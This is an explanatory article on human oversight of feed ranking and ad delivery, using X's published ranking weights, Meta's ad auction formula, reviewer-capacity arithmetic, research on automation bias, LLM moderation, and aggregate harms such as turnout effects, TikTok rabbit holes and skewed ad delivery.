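# Human oversight of feed ranking and ad targeting at scale

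## How feeds and ads are chosen, and what overseeing them could mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees in an app, such as posts, videos or products. Feed ranking is the ordering step. Advertising on the same platforms has two stages. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad. In ad delivery, the platform uses an auction and predictions to choose which of those people see it. Human oversight of these systems means that people can examine and change what the software does. Large platforms make these choices billions of times a day, so what people examine matters a great deal.

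### From opening the app to seeing a post

When a user, Ana, opens X (formerly Twitter), she looks at For You, the default feed. X is a convenient example because it publishes much of its ranking code. Social Media Today reports that X first did so in 2023, then left the code without updates for years despite promising to keep it current. X released a new version in January 2026 and a much larger one that August. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, notes that the August release includes the settings that weigh different signals but leaves out the systems that use Grok, an AI model, to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. X says it keeps those systems private so that spammers cannot work around them.

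The most detailed explanation of the August code is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the repository with the help of AI. Its finer details may therefore be unreliable, but its outline matches the description X published in May.

When Ana opens the app, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One source, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for promising posts by people she does not follow. It compares a numerical representation of each post with a numerical representation of Ana. Hers combines her recent activity with a longer-term profile. This preselection is standard on large platforms. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, explain that catalogues grew to hundreds of millions of items, far too many for one ranking model to evaluate at every request.

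The ranking model, also named Phoenix, then estimates about sixty separate things for each candidate post. These include how likely Ana is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, how likely she is to mute, block or report the author or the post, and how many seconds she will look at it. The model makes these estimates for each post without comparing it with the other candidates.

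The software then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

People at X set these weights. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 5. Reactions that signal displeasure have large negative weights: −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Social Media Today lists the same four negative weights.

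These weights apply to the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take a given action, not to the number of likes or reports a post already has. Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

An invented example with three posts shows how much depends on a single weight. It leaves out the other fifty-odd terms and assumes the model makes the following predictions for Ana.

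| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Report | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's holiday photo | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B: a stranger's political provocation | 4% | 2% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| C: a news article from an account she follows | 12% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For post B the sum is 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.12 − 234 × 0.001, or about 0.41. Almost all of its positive score comes from the chance that Ana will reply. With X's published reply weight of 5, the order is B, A, C. If someone at X lowered that weight to 1 while the posts and the model's predictions about Ana stayed the same, the order would become A, C, B, and the provocation would drop from first to last.

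The weighted sum is still not the final order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments on top of it:

- If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the software squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can get a lift to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that new material has some route into the feed.
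- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts Ana does not follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. (In the example this would cut post B from 0.41 to 0.30, which still leaves it first.)
- A final step trades score against variety, so that near-identical posts do not fill the screen.

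Fifty posts remain after this step. A set of visibility rules then decides whether each is shown, shown behind a warning, or removed. Following an author exempts that author's posts from 26 of these checks, so a post can be removed from a stranger's feed and still reach a follower. Ana ends up with 35 posts, and the extra fifteen are there to replace any that the visibility rules remove. Finally, the software inserts the ads and may reorder the posts again so that each ad appears next to suitable material.

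### From an advertiser's choice to an ad on the screen

Before Ana can see an ad, a person outside the platform chooses whom to target. An employer who wants delivery drivers, for example, might target all adults within fifty kilometres of a city. This makes those adults eligible to see the ad, but which of them actually see it also depends on other advertisers, because many have targeted the same people and ad slots are limited.

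Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, fills each place by auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which the ads compete:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score estimates how good the ad's text and images are. The ad with the highest total value wins the ad slot.

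Suppose the employer's ad competes with an ad for running shoes, and both advertisers have targeted every adult in the city. Using invented numbers again, the job ad has a bid of $4 and a quality score of 0.01, and the shoe ad has a bid of $1.50 and a quality score of 0.02. The model predicts a 1% chance that Ana will click the job ad and a 3% chance that she will click the shoe ad. The job ad's total value is 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05, and the shoe ad's is 1.50 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.065. Ana therefore sees the shoe ad, although the employer bid more than twice as much.

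Ben lives next door to Ana. The model predicts a 2% chance that he will click on the job ad and a 1% chance that he will click on the shoe ad, so the job ad wins, 0.09 to 0.035. Ben sees the job ad and Ana does not, although the employer never chose between them.

Imana and colleagues point out that ad delivery can favour some demographic groups even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral, because the platform's predictions differ from one user to the next. The distinction between targeting and delivery therefore matters for oversight, since someone who inspected only the employer's settings would find nothing to object to.

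The advertiser can see little of this. On Meta's platforms, advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bidding to Meta, which adjusts the bid for each user. Machine learning at Meta controls every term in the formula, and Meta does not report the individual bids or the cost of each user to the advertiser. In the example, a bid of $6 would have been enough to show Ana the job ad (6 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07), but the employer would not know that. Meta could change the bid itself, as it does for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice.

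### How often this happens

The clearest figures on scale come from a post that Twitter's engineers published in 2023. The company has since rebuilt the feed, but the figures still show the order of magnitude. The ranking pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day, or roughly 58,000 times a second. Each run used 220 seconds of processor time but finished in less than 1.5 seconds on average, which was possible only because many machines worked in parallel.

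Users were posting about 500 million tweets a day. In each run, the software tried to pick the best 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then scored those candidates using thousands of input features. If every run had its full 1,500 candidates, the network produced about 7.5 trillion scores a day. Twitter said it delivered more than 150 billion tweets a day to people's devices.

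The work per request has grown since. The number of predictions for each post has risen from ten in the 2023 model to about sixty in the 2026 code, and the pool of candidates has grown from 1,500 to a few thousand. X saves some work by reusing results. If Ana refreshes her feed within three minutes, the software can use candidates it has already scored, provided at least 500 are available.

### Where a person can step in

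A person could intervene in all this at the single decision, in the running system, or in its goals and design.

In per-decision review, a person examines one ranking or ad decision and can change it. A reviewer would look at Ana's 35 posts and perhaps move the provocative one down, or ask why the shoe ad beat the job ad and perhaps overrule the auction. This is the most precise kind of intervention, and also the narrowest. Ben's feed would stay the same, and the change wouldn't carry over to Ana's next feed, because the software computes a new order once the three minutes are up.

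Ana has a little influence here because she can tap "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the high weight on such feedback in the 2023 formula, since it let users improve their feeds by teaching the system what they did not want. Her tap informs later predictions, but it does not give her a way to contest the choice of the post she has just seen.

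The alternative is system-level oversight, in which people examine and change the system's goals, rules, data or overall results rather than its individual decisions. While the system is running, they monitor totals and samples, and stop, filter or adjust something when these look wrong. For example, X's code can withhold a fixed percentage of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments, although the percentage is currently zero by default. The code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with electoral law, and such a filter can work on Ana's feed without anyone looking at it.

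At the earlier stage of setting goals and designing the system, people decide what it should maximise, which data it may use and what options its users get. In the best-known case, around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by how often people clicked on them to ranking them by how long people watched. Gamba and colleagues give two explanations. Clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time was arguably a better sign that viewers found a video worthwhile. Watch time also converts more directly into advertising revenue. Both explanations can be true, and researchers still disagree about whether watch time measures satisfaction or merely what holds people's attention. This one decision about the goal changed what an enormous number of people saw, which no review of individual recommendations could have done. Gamba and colleagues call the choice of such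 a metric "a political choice embedded in a loss function", the loss function being the formula a model learns to minimise.

Commercial preferences can enter the design just as quietly. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the 2023 code, a paid subscription could quadruple the score of a user's posts among followers and double it among everyone else.

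Governments have begun to regulate at this level too. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is strictest for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Among other things, these platforms must assess the risks their recommender systems create and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour.

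In practice, the running system is hard to separate from its design, as a recent study of X shows. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research by Ziv Epstein of Stanford and his co-authors, who followed 715 American X users. The users filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. The researchers found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with users' stated values. Epstein suspected that the cause was the heavy weight on replies, which made up less than 7% of interactions, but he said only that there was "some evidence" for this.

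Nikita Bier, whom Engadget calls X's former head of product, was more definite. He wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor, that the company knew angry replies were spreading such posts, and that it had changed the weighting the month before. So people at X had noticed a pattern in the system's overall results and changed its design in response. Bier says the change greatly reduced the problem, but his statement is the only evidence Engadget cites.

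X raised the weight on replies to friends, meaning accounts that follow each other, without lowering the weight on replies to strangers. In the three-post example, the holiday photo would climb from 0.25 to 0.55 and overtake the provocation, which would stay at 0.41. A user with no mutual follows would get no benefit. The size of the change is unclear from outside. Bier called it a "15x boost", but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the new weight four times the old one.

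## Why people cannot review the decisions one by one

The case against having people review each decision has three parts: there are too many feeds for people to read, the software serves each one too quickly for anyone to step in, and people who check a machine that is mostly right tend to miss its mistakes. The first two arguments are weaker than they look because they depend heavily on how a company chooses to run its service.

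### Too many feeds

Suppose a reviewer gives each feed ten seconds, barely enough to notice something alarming. Twitter's 5 billion ranking runs a day would then take 50 billion seconds to review. A reviewer who spends six hours a day looking at feeds works 21,600 seconds, so the company would need about 2.3 million reviewers every day:

5,000,000,000 × 10 ÷ 21,600 ≈ 2,315,000

About 580,000 reviewers would be at work at any moment, in four shifts. If everyone had two days off a week, the company would have to employ 3.2 million people, and more if users mostly open the app in the evening.

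Even if X now ranked feeds only a tenth as often as in 2023, it would need about 230,000 reviewers. By comparison, Meta has relied on tens of thousands of contract moderators worldwide, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026).

Ten seconds is also far too short, because Ana receives 35 posts and a reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need almost three minutes. That brings the total to about 40 million reviewers. They would still see only the posts the software picked, so they couldn't tell whether it had left out something better. Ads are even harder to review. Twitter said in 2019 that it evaluated hundreds of thousands of candidate ads for each request. A person who spent one second on each of 200,000 ads would need more than nine working days to check a single ad slot.

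Clyde (2021) concludes in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a company with enough people to review every decision properly would not need the software, because those people could make the decisions themselves. This overstates the problem a little for feeds, because reading 35 posts is much easier than finding them among hundreds of millions. A reviewer could catch a vile post without being able to build a feed. But to judge whether these were the right posts for Ana, the reviewer would have to repeat much of the software's work.

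### Too little time

A ten-second check before delivery would increase Ana's wait from about 1.5 seconds to more than eleven, even if a reviewer were available immediately. Reading the posts one by one would increase it to about three minutes.

A reviewer who looks at the feed afterwards can still get a post taken down before more people see it, or alert engineers to a fault, but Ana has already read her feed. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) treats the moment before a decision takes effect as the critical one, because a person can still prevent harm then. With a feed, that moment lasts about a second. Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote the paper, but it does not state the EDPS's policy.

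Speed is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. A company could prepare feeds overnight and give reviewers hours to look at them.

### What people miss when they check a machine

Even with enough reviewers and time, the reviews might be poor because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less carefully than one otherwise would. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a feed reviewer passes an abusive post because no filter flagged it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it, as when a reviewer removes a harmless joke because a filter labelled it hateful.

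The broadest review of the evidence, Green's (2022) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Green uses "human oversight" to mean per-decision review, in which a person exercises judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human input be "meaningful".

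Green argues that none of these requirements reliably protects people:

- An agency can get around a restriction on purely automated decisions by having someone approve every output.
- Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several US jurisdictions had the opposite problem. They frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.
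- "Meaningful" oversight usually requires that the person understand the system. In some experiments, however, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when these were wrong.

Some evidence is more encouraging. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also mentions the promising technique of having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. For a feed, the reviewer would have to sort Ana's posts before seeing the software's order, which would take much longer than ten seconds.

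In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check that it is working. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

He also thinks weak oversight does harm of its own by making a bad system look safe and shifting the blame to the person nearest to it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. On a platform, the blame could fall on a moderator who had ten seconds to review a decision.

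Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm and provide evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. That evidence would come from laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the system after adopting it. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the City Council's approval. Green wrote about public agencies, so his second stage has no obvious equivalent at a private company. But his proposal makes the same shift from reviewing individual decisions to overseeing the system, including whether and how it should run.

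The authors of the European Union's paper still see a use for human oversight, as one safeguard among several. They take four conditions for it from research by Sterz and colleagues:

- The person can intervene and override the decision.
- The person has the information needed to understand and evaluate it.
- The person has the authority to override it when appropriate.
- The person's intentions fit the role, for example a real concern for fairness.

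A reviewer of Ana's feed would have only about a second to intervene. The relevant information includes about sixty predictions for each post and a long record of what Ana has done on the app, which is too much to review in that time. Showing that record to a stranger would also create a privacy problem.

The other two conditions depend on the employer. The paper describes experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

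### Would feed reviewers make the same mistakes?

Almost all of this evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences for one person, such as whether to arrest, detain, treat, hire or lend, but some of it probably applies to feeds too. According to the European Union's paper, people grow less vigilant when a system rarely fails, and a feed reviewer would see long runs of ordinary posts, such as holiday photos and football results. Airport X-ray software keeps security staff alert by inserting images of fictional threats at random, and a platform could also insert bad posts into a reviewer's queue. Aviation research cited in the paper suggests that people defer more to a system under time pressure, and feed reviewers would have very little time.

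Other findings may not carry over. The racial disparities that Green reports arose when judges decided whether to detain people before trial, and a person sorting posts might err in quite different ways. Nobody could count those errors without guidance on what a good result is, because Ana's feed has no correct order. The paper makes a similar point about music recommendations, whose quality depends on the listener, and says that people who oversee such systems need this guidance. It also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and became much less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. The researchers could measure this because each suggestion was right or wrong.

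A mistake in one feed also matters much less than a mistake in a bail hearing. Carelessness that would be intolerable in court might be acceptable in a feed, at least if each decision is considered on its own.

Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that people can make recommender systems worse. They focus on cascades, in which several seemingly trivial faults build on one another until they cause a larger failure. In recommender systems, people often work upstream, judging the quality of data or search results. A wrong judgement there can lead to poor recommendations, and the effect may show only much later.

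Suppose reviewers who don't know a dialect label harmless posts in it as abusive. The software then shows such posts less often, so they get fewer replies. The ranking model learns to predict few replies to them and shows them even less. A reviewer who checks feeds one at a time can't see the problem, because the posts are missing from those feeds.

This three-page position paper reports no new measurements. Its main figure, that human overseers were right only about half the time, comes from the Joint Research Centre's study of hiring and lending, so it is not independent evidence about feeds. The mechanism seems plausible to the extent that a system learns from people's judgements, but how often it causes real damage is unknown. Kennedy and colleagues want designers to think harder about what they expect people in these systems to do, and researchers to study where people fail at it, but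 they do not want to remove people from the systems.

### If the service were smaller or slower

The arithmetic so far assumes the service as it is, but a company chose to run it that way. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie has questioned whether automated moderation is a necessary response to scale. Green argues that if an algorithm is too flawed to run without frequent human corrections, governments should improve it or, if they cannot, stop using it. Someone could similarly argue that a platform should be smaller if it is too large to supervise.

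The table shows how much different choices would reduce the work. It uses Twitter's published figures, including a 2019 count of over 100 million daily users, and assumes each person spends six hours a day reviewing.

| What people review each day | Number | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feed, at a glance | 5 billion | 10 seconds | 2.3 million |
| Every feed, post by post | 5 billion | 175 seconds | 40 million |
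| One feed per user per day, post by post | 100 million | 175 seconds | 810,000 |
| Every new post, once | 500 million | 10 seconds | 230,000 |
| The most widely seen 1% of new posts | 5 million | 60 seconds | 14,000 |

Slowing the service to one feed a day would cut the work by a factor of fifty. Reviewers would have time to read each feed before delivery, but the company would still need 810,000 of them. Users would also lose breaking news and quick conversation, and the company would lose most of its chances to show ads.

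Splitting a large service into smaller ones would not reduce the total number of reviewers needed. A company with 50,000 reviewers could read about 6 million feeds a day, roughly one eight-hundredth of Twitter's total. Serving the other users would take hundreds of similar companies, each with its own 50,000 reviewers. Fewer reviewers would be needed only if people opened fewer feeds or if many people shared the same one. Personalising feeds for a million readers takes at least a million decisions, compared with one for an editor who chooses a single front page for all of them. So a company could make full review possible by giving up most personalisation.

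The capacity argument shows that nobody can review every decision in a fast, personalised feed of this size. The objection is right that this does not show that companies have to offer such a feed, or that the public has to accept one. But reviewing every decision would require a very different product.

### Reviewing only some of the posts

A more modest proposal is to keep the service as it is and have people review only the posts that are widely seen or likely to do harm. Judging by the table, this looks quite practical. On average, Twitter showed each new tweet about 300 times (150 billion ÷ 500 million, ignoring older posts), and a reviewer who checks a post once covers all of its later showings. About 14,000 people could spend a minute on each of the most widely seen 1%. The platform could also pause a post after a certain number of showings until a person had reviewed it.

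This is worth doing, but the reviewer is now judging the post instead of the ranking. The stranger's political provocation that came first in Ana's feed may break no rule, and a reviewer would then be right to leave it up. But that doesn't settle whether it should be first for Ana, or for a hundred thousand people like her. Some harms can't be seen in any one decision, so a reviewer can miss them however carefully the company selects the cases.

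Someone or something must also select which decisions people review. Clyde points out that a social network's software first decides which posts look suspicious, and which of those to remove at once instead of passing them to a moderator. If the software finds nothing suspicious in a post, the moderator never sees it. The European Union's paper similarly warns that a system may fail to recognise an unusual case and so never hand it over. A company can reduce this problem by also sending moderators a random sample of unflagged posts.

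The choice of cases can also favour some users over others. Kennedy and colleagues point to "analog privilege", the concentration of human attention on high-value accounts. A rule that sends widely seen posts to human reviewers would tend to have this effect, since well-known accounts reach more viewers. They also cite a review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which found that Meta's software proactively flagged potentially violating Arabic content at a much higher rate than Hebrew content. This was probably because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew. If people had reviewed only what the software flagged, their reviews would have had the same imbalance.

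### Letting AI do the reviewing

If people are too few and too slow to review every decision, AI systems might do the rest of the reviewing. Meta is already trying this in content moderation. Large language models (LLMs) have taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the shift also covers ad review.

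Meta says that in its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its policies and found 10% more real violations. The Financial Times expects the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason. But one employee told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta staff made similar complaints to the Guardian, saying that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English.

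Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose that 95% of posts are in widely used languages and 5% are in a less common one, and that human reviewers get 10% of each group wrong. If an AI reviewer gets 8% wrong in the large group and 22% in the small one, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 22% = 8.7%. It makes 13% fewer mistakes than the human reviewers overall, but more than twice as many in the less common language. These numbers are invented, but a real average could hide a similar difference, so a single average is not enough to judge such a system.

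Levi and colleagues, who work at the brand-safety company Zefr, compared AI models with professional reviewers on the accuracy and cost of classifying 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They judged the models effective but described some failures. The task was also narrow, since the models saw at most the first minute of each video and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it featured alcohol. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) used a harder test, built from ten existing collections of text that people had labelled for problems such as hate speech, sexism and emotional toxicity. It found weaknesses in the LLM moderators and recommended adding human oversight.

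Many designs therefore divide the work. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes an approach in which LLMs decide easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons to consider in hard ones, such as those that depend on cultural context or involve unclear intent. For example, an LLM can point the reviewer to the relevant part of a long policy. The survey also suggests using an LLM to check the reviewer's explanation for vagueness or misunderstanding. In trials in academic peer review, such feedback made reviews more specific.

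The difficulty is to know which cases are hard. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a second model that learns from an LLM's output when the LLM is likely to be wrong. The system then weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of human review. In its simplest form, the rule is to send a case to a person when

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a human review

If a review costs 10 cents and the company puts the cost of a mistake at $5, people should review every case with more than a 2% chance of error. The researchers found that their method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing ways of estimating an LLM's uncertainty.

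Such a method could make the number of feeds to review manageable. If it sent people 1% of 5 billion feeds, the company would need about 23,000 reviewers spending ten seconds on each feed. But the rule depends on how much someone decides a mistake costs. If the company in the example put that cost at 50 cents instead of $5, people would see only the cases with more than a 20% chance of error. The method also never sends people a mistake that neither model predicts.

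The AI reviewer also makes too many decisions for people to check one by one. Someone still has to check the reviewer as a whole, because it can repeat one mistake millions of times. It may also share the faults of whatever it learned from. Meta's models train on past decisions by human reviewers, so if those reviewers misread a dialect, the models may learn to misread it too. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* describes X's ranking model as based on Grok, which also helps decide whether posts break X's rules. This overlap is a reason to test whether the ranking model and the reviewer make the same mistakes, though it does not prove that they do.

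These measurements are also about moderation, where the reviewer compares a post with a written policy. For an AI to review feed ranking, people would have to write a standard for what Ana ought to see. They would then have to compare a sample of the AI's verdicts with their own careful judgements in each language, including cases in which it found nothing wrong.

Meta says people will continue to train, evaluate and oversee its AI systems, The Tech Portal reports. Employees who spoke to the Guardian described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff.

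## Why harm can be missed even if every decision is reviewed

Even if X found its 40 million reviewers, all of them were careful, and users didn't mind the wait, the platform could still do serious harm. Each reviewer would judge one feed or one ad and pass it if nothing was wrong with it, but some harms appear only across many feeds or ads taken together.

A reviewer who examines one decision at a time can miss harm that builds up from small effects, because finding it requires looking at many decisions together. Small effects can add up across many people, and detecting them takes a comparison between people who saw something and people who didn't. They can also add up within one person who sees the same kind of post over and over, which takes a look back over that person's history to find. When they add up across groups, so that one group gets fewer chances than another, finding the difference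 takes a count of who saw what.

### Small changes across many people

Suppose a post raises a viewer's chance of doing something, such as voting or skipping a vaccination, by 1 in 1,000. No viewer would notice, and a reviewer would see an ordinary post. But if 50 million people see the post, an expected 50,000 more of them will act that way (50,000,000 × 0.001), and nobody could say which ones it had swayed.

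A well-known experiment on Facebook measured an effect nearly this small. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided the American adults who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, into three groups:

- About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had.
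- About 611,000 people saw the same message without the friends.
- About 613,000 people saw no message.

The researchers, two of whom worked at Facebook, then checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The message without the faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

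From this, Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. That looks too low, since 0.39% of 60 million is 234,000. But they counted only users they could match to a voting record, and then scaled up because their records covered about 40% of registered voters:

6,300,000 × 0.0039 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 61,000

In effect they assumed that the message did nothing to anyone they couldn't match, which is cautious.

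The researchers attributed another 280,000 votes to close friends of people who saw the message. This figure is less certain because it involves two multiplications. They estimated that each close friend who saw the message made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, then multiplied that by the number of close friends and by the number of users. The total could be too high if a fifth friend has less effect than the first.

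The combined 340,000 votes were about 0.14% of the voting-age population. That share is small, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

Facebook showed almost everyone a message encouraging them to vote, which is hardly harmful. But a company could show the same message mainly to people who lean towards one party. Every reviewer would see a polite reminder to vote and approve it. The harm would depend on who received the reminder and who didn't, which reviewers can't see from any one person's feed.

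Reading more feeds would not reveal the effect either. If about half of people vote anyway, a change in turnout of 1 person in 1,000 is hard to tell from chance. A company would need to compare about 2 million people who saw the message with 2 million who didn't for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

### The same kind of post, again and again

Suppose Ana watches a workout video to the end, and her video app then fills 24 of the 40 places in her daily feed with videos about exercise and diet. After a month she has seen 720 of them. Each shows someone lifting weights or cooking lunch, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove any of them. But if Ana is recovering from an eating disorder, seeing all 720 may be bad for her.

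Young people describe this pattern in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, an interview study about TikTok and eating disorders. Participants said that after watching a single video, they kept getting more like it, a theme the researchers named "View One, See More". The content they found unhelpful included "What I Eat In A Day" challenges, before-and-after pictures of weight gain, and gym videos from accounts that presented themselves as recovery accounts. A rule against promoting eating disorders would probably allow much of this content.

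Researchers can't establish from interviews how often this happens, but they can measure it with test accounts that imitate users. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) tracked such accounts on TikTok for seven days, at 40 videos a day, and recorded what share of the videos concerned mental health. The accounts began with a search and had similar shares on the first day. After that, how an account interacted with the videos mattered more than its initial search. Accounts that engaged with the topic were shown more of it, including potentially harmful videos as well as supportive ones. Avoiding the topic greatly reduced the share, but a similar proportion of the remaining videos on it were potentially harmful.

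The feed can narrow quickly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots with different interests and found that videos matching a bot's interest typically became much more common within its first 200 videos. A person watching 40 videos a day would see that many in five days. The variety of videos then declined gradually, and the bots shown the most videos matching their interest saw the fewest new hashtags.

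Users can signal that they dislike a topic, but the effect may not last. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, though the researchers considered the option badly buried in TikTok's interface. Once accounts stopped signalling that they disliked a topic, it dominated many of their feeds again.

All of these audits count videos, and none measures whether anyone got worse. The closest evidence comes from people with eating disorders. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* describes an analysis by Griffiths and colleagues of over a million videos from data donated by users. TikTok disproportionately recommended videos about appearance, dieting and exercise to users with eating disorders, whether or not they had "liked" such videos. The app could be making the illness worse, or people who are already ill could be watching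 these videos for longer, which leads the software to recommend more of them. Both may be true, and in either case it would be a problem for a feed to respond to an illness by showing more of what aggravates it.

Someone who looked through Ana's whole month would see the repetition at once, and repeated content is part of an EU finding on TikTok that a later section covers. But they would be reading Ana's private history and judging the videos as a whole. They would also struggle to say which of the 720 videos to remove, because no single video turns a reasonable amount into too much.

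### Who sees which ad

In the earlier example, it isn't suspicious that Ben saw the job ad while his neighbour Ana saw an ad for running shoes. Each impression goes to one person, so it can't show whether the job ad reaches men more often than women. Discrimination can become visible only when someone counts many impressions.

Say that half of an ad's viewers should be men, but 60% are. The z-score measures how surprising that is, as the distance from the expected share in standard errors:

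z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ √(expected share × (1 − expected share) ÷ number of impressions)

With 100 impressions, this is 0.10 ÷ √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 2. The same split becomes much stronger evidence as the numbers grow:

| Impressions | Men and women | z-score | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the odds are really even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 0.6 | about 75% |
| 100 | 60 and 40 | 2.0 | about 6% |
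| 1,000 | 600 and 400 | 6.3 | less than one in a billion |

The calculation treats impressions as independent, but five impressions of an ad on the same person aren't quite independent. Counting people reached instead of impressions avoids this problem. A high z-score also doesn't mean a difference is large. With a million impressions, a split of 50.5% to 49.5% has a z-score of 10, although a difference that small would rarely matter.

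The harder problem is knowing what share to expect. Perhaps more men were online that day, or shoe companies were bidding heavily for women. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, dealt with this by buying several Facebook ads at a time. The ads ran simultaneously, with the same budget and the same target audience, so rival bids and the time of day affected them all equally. If one ad still reached far more men than another, the cause had to be the content of the ads and what Facebook's software made of it. To compare two ads, the researchers used a version of the same formula:

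z = (share for ad 1 − share for ad 2) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂))

Here p is the share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached. They required a z-score of at least 2.576, which corresponds to 99% confidence.

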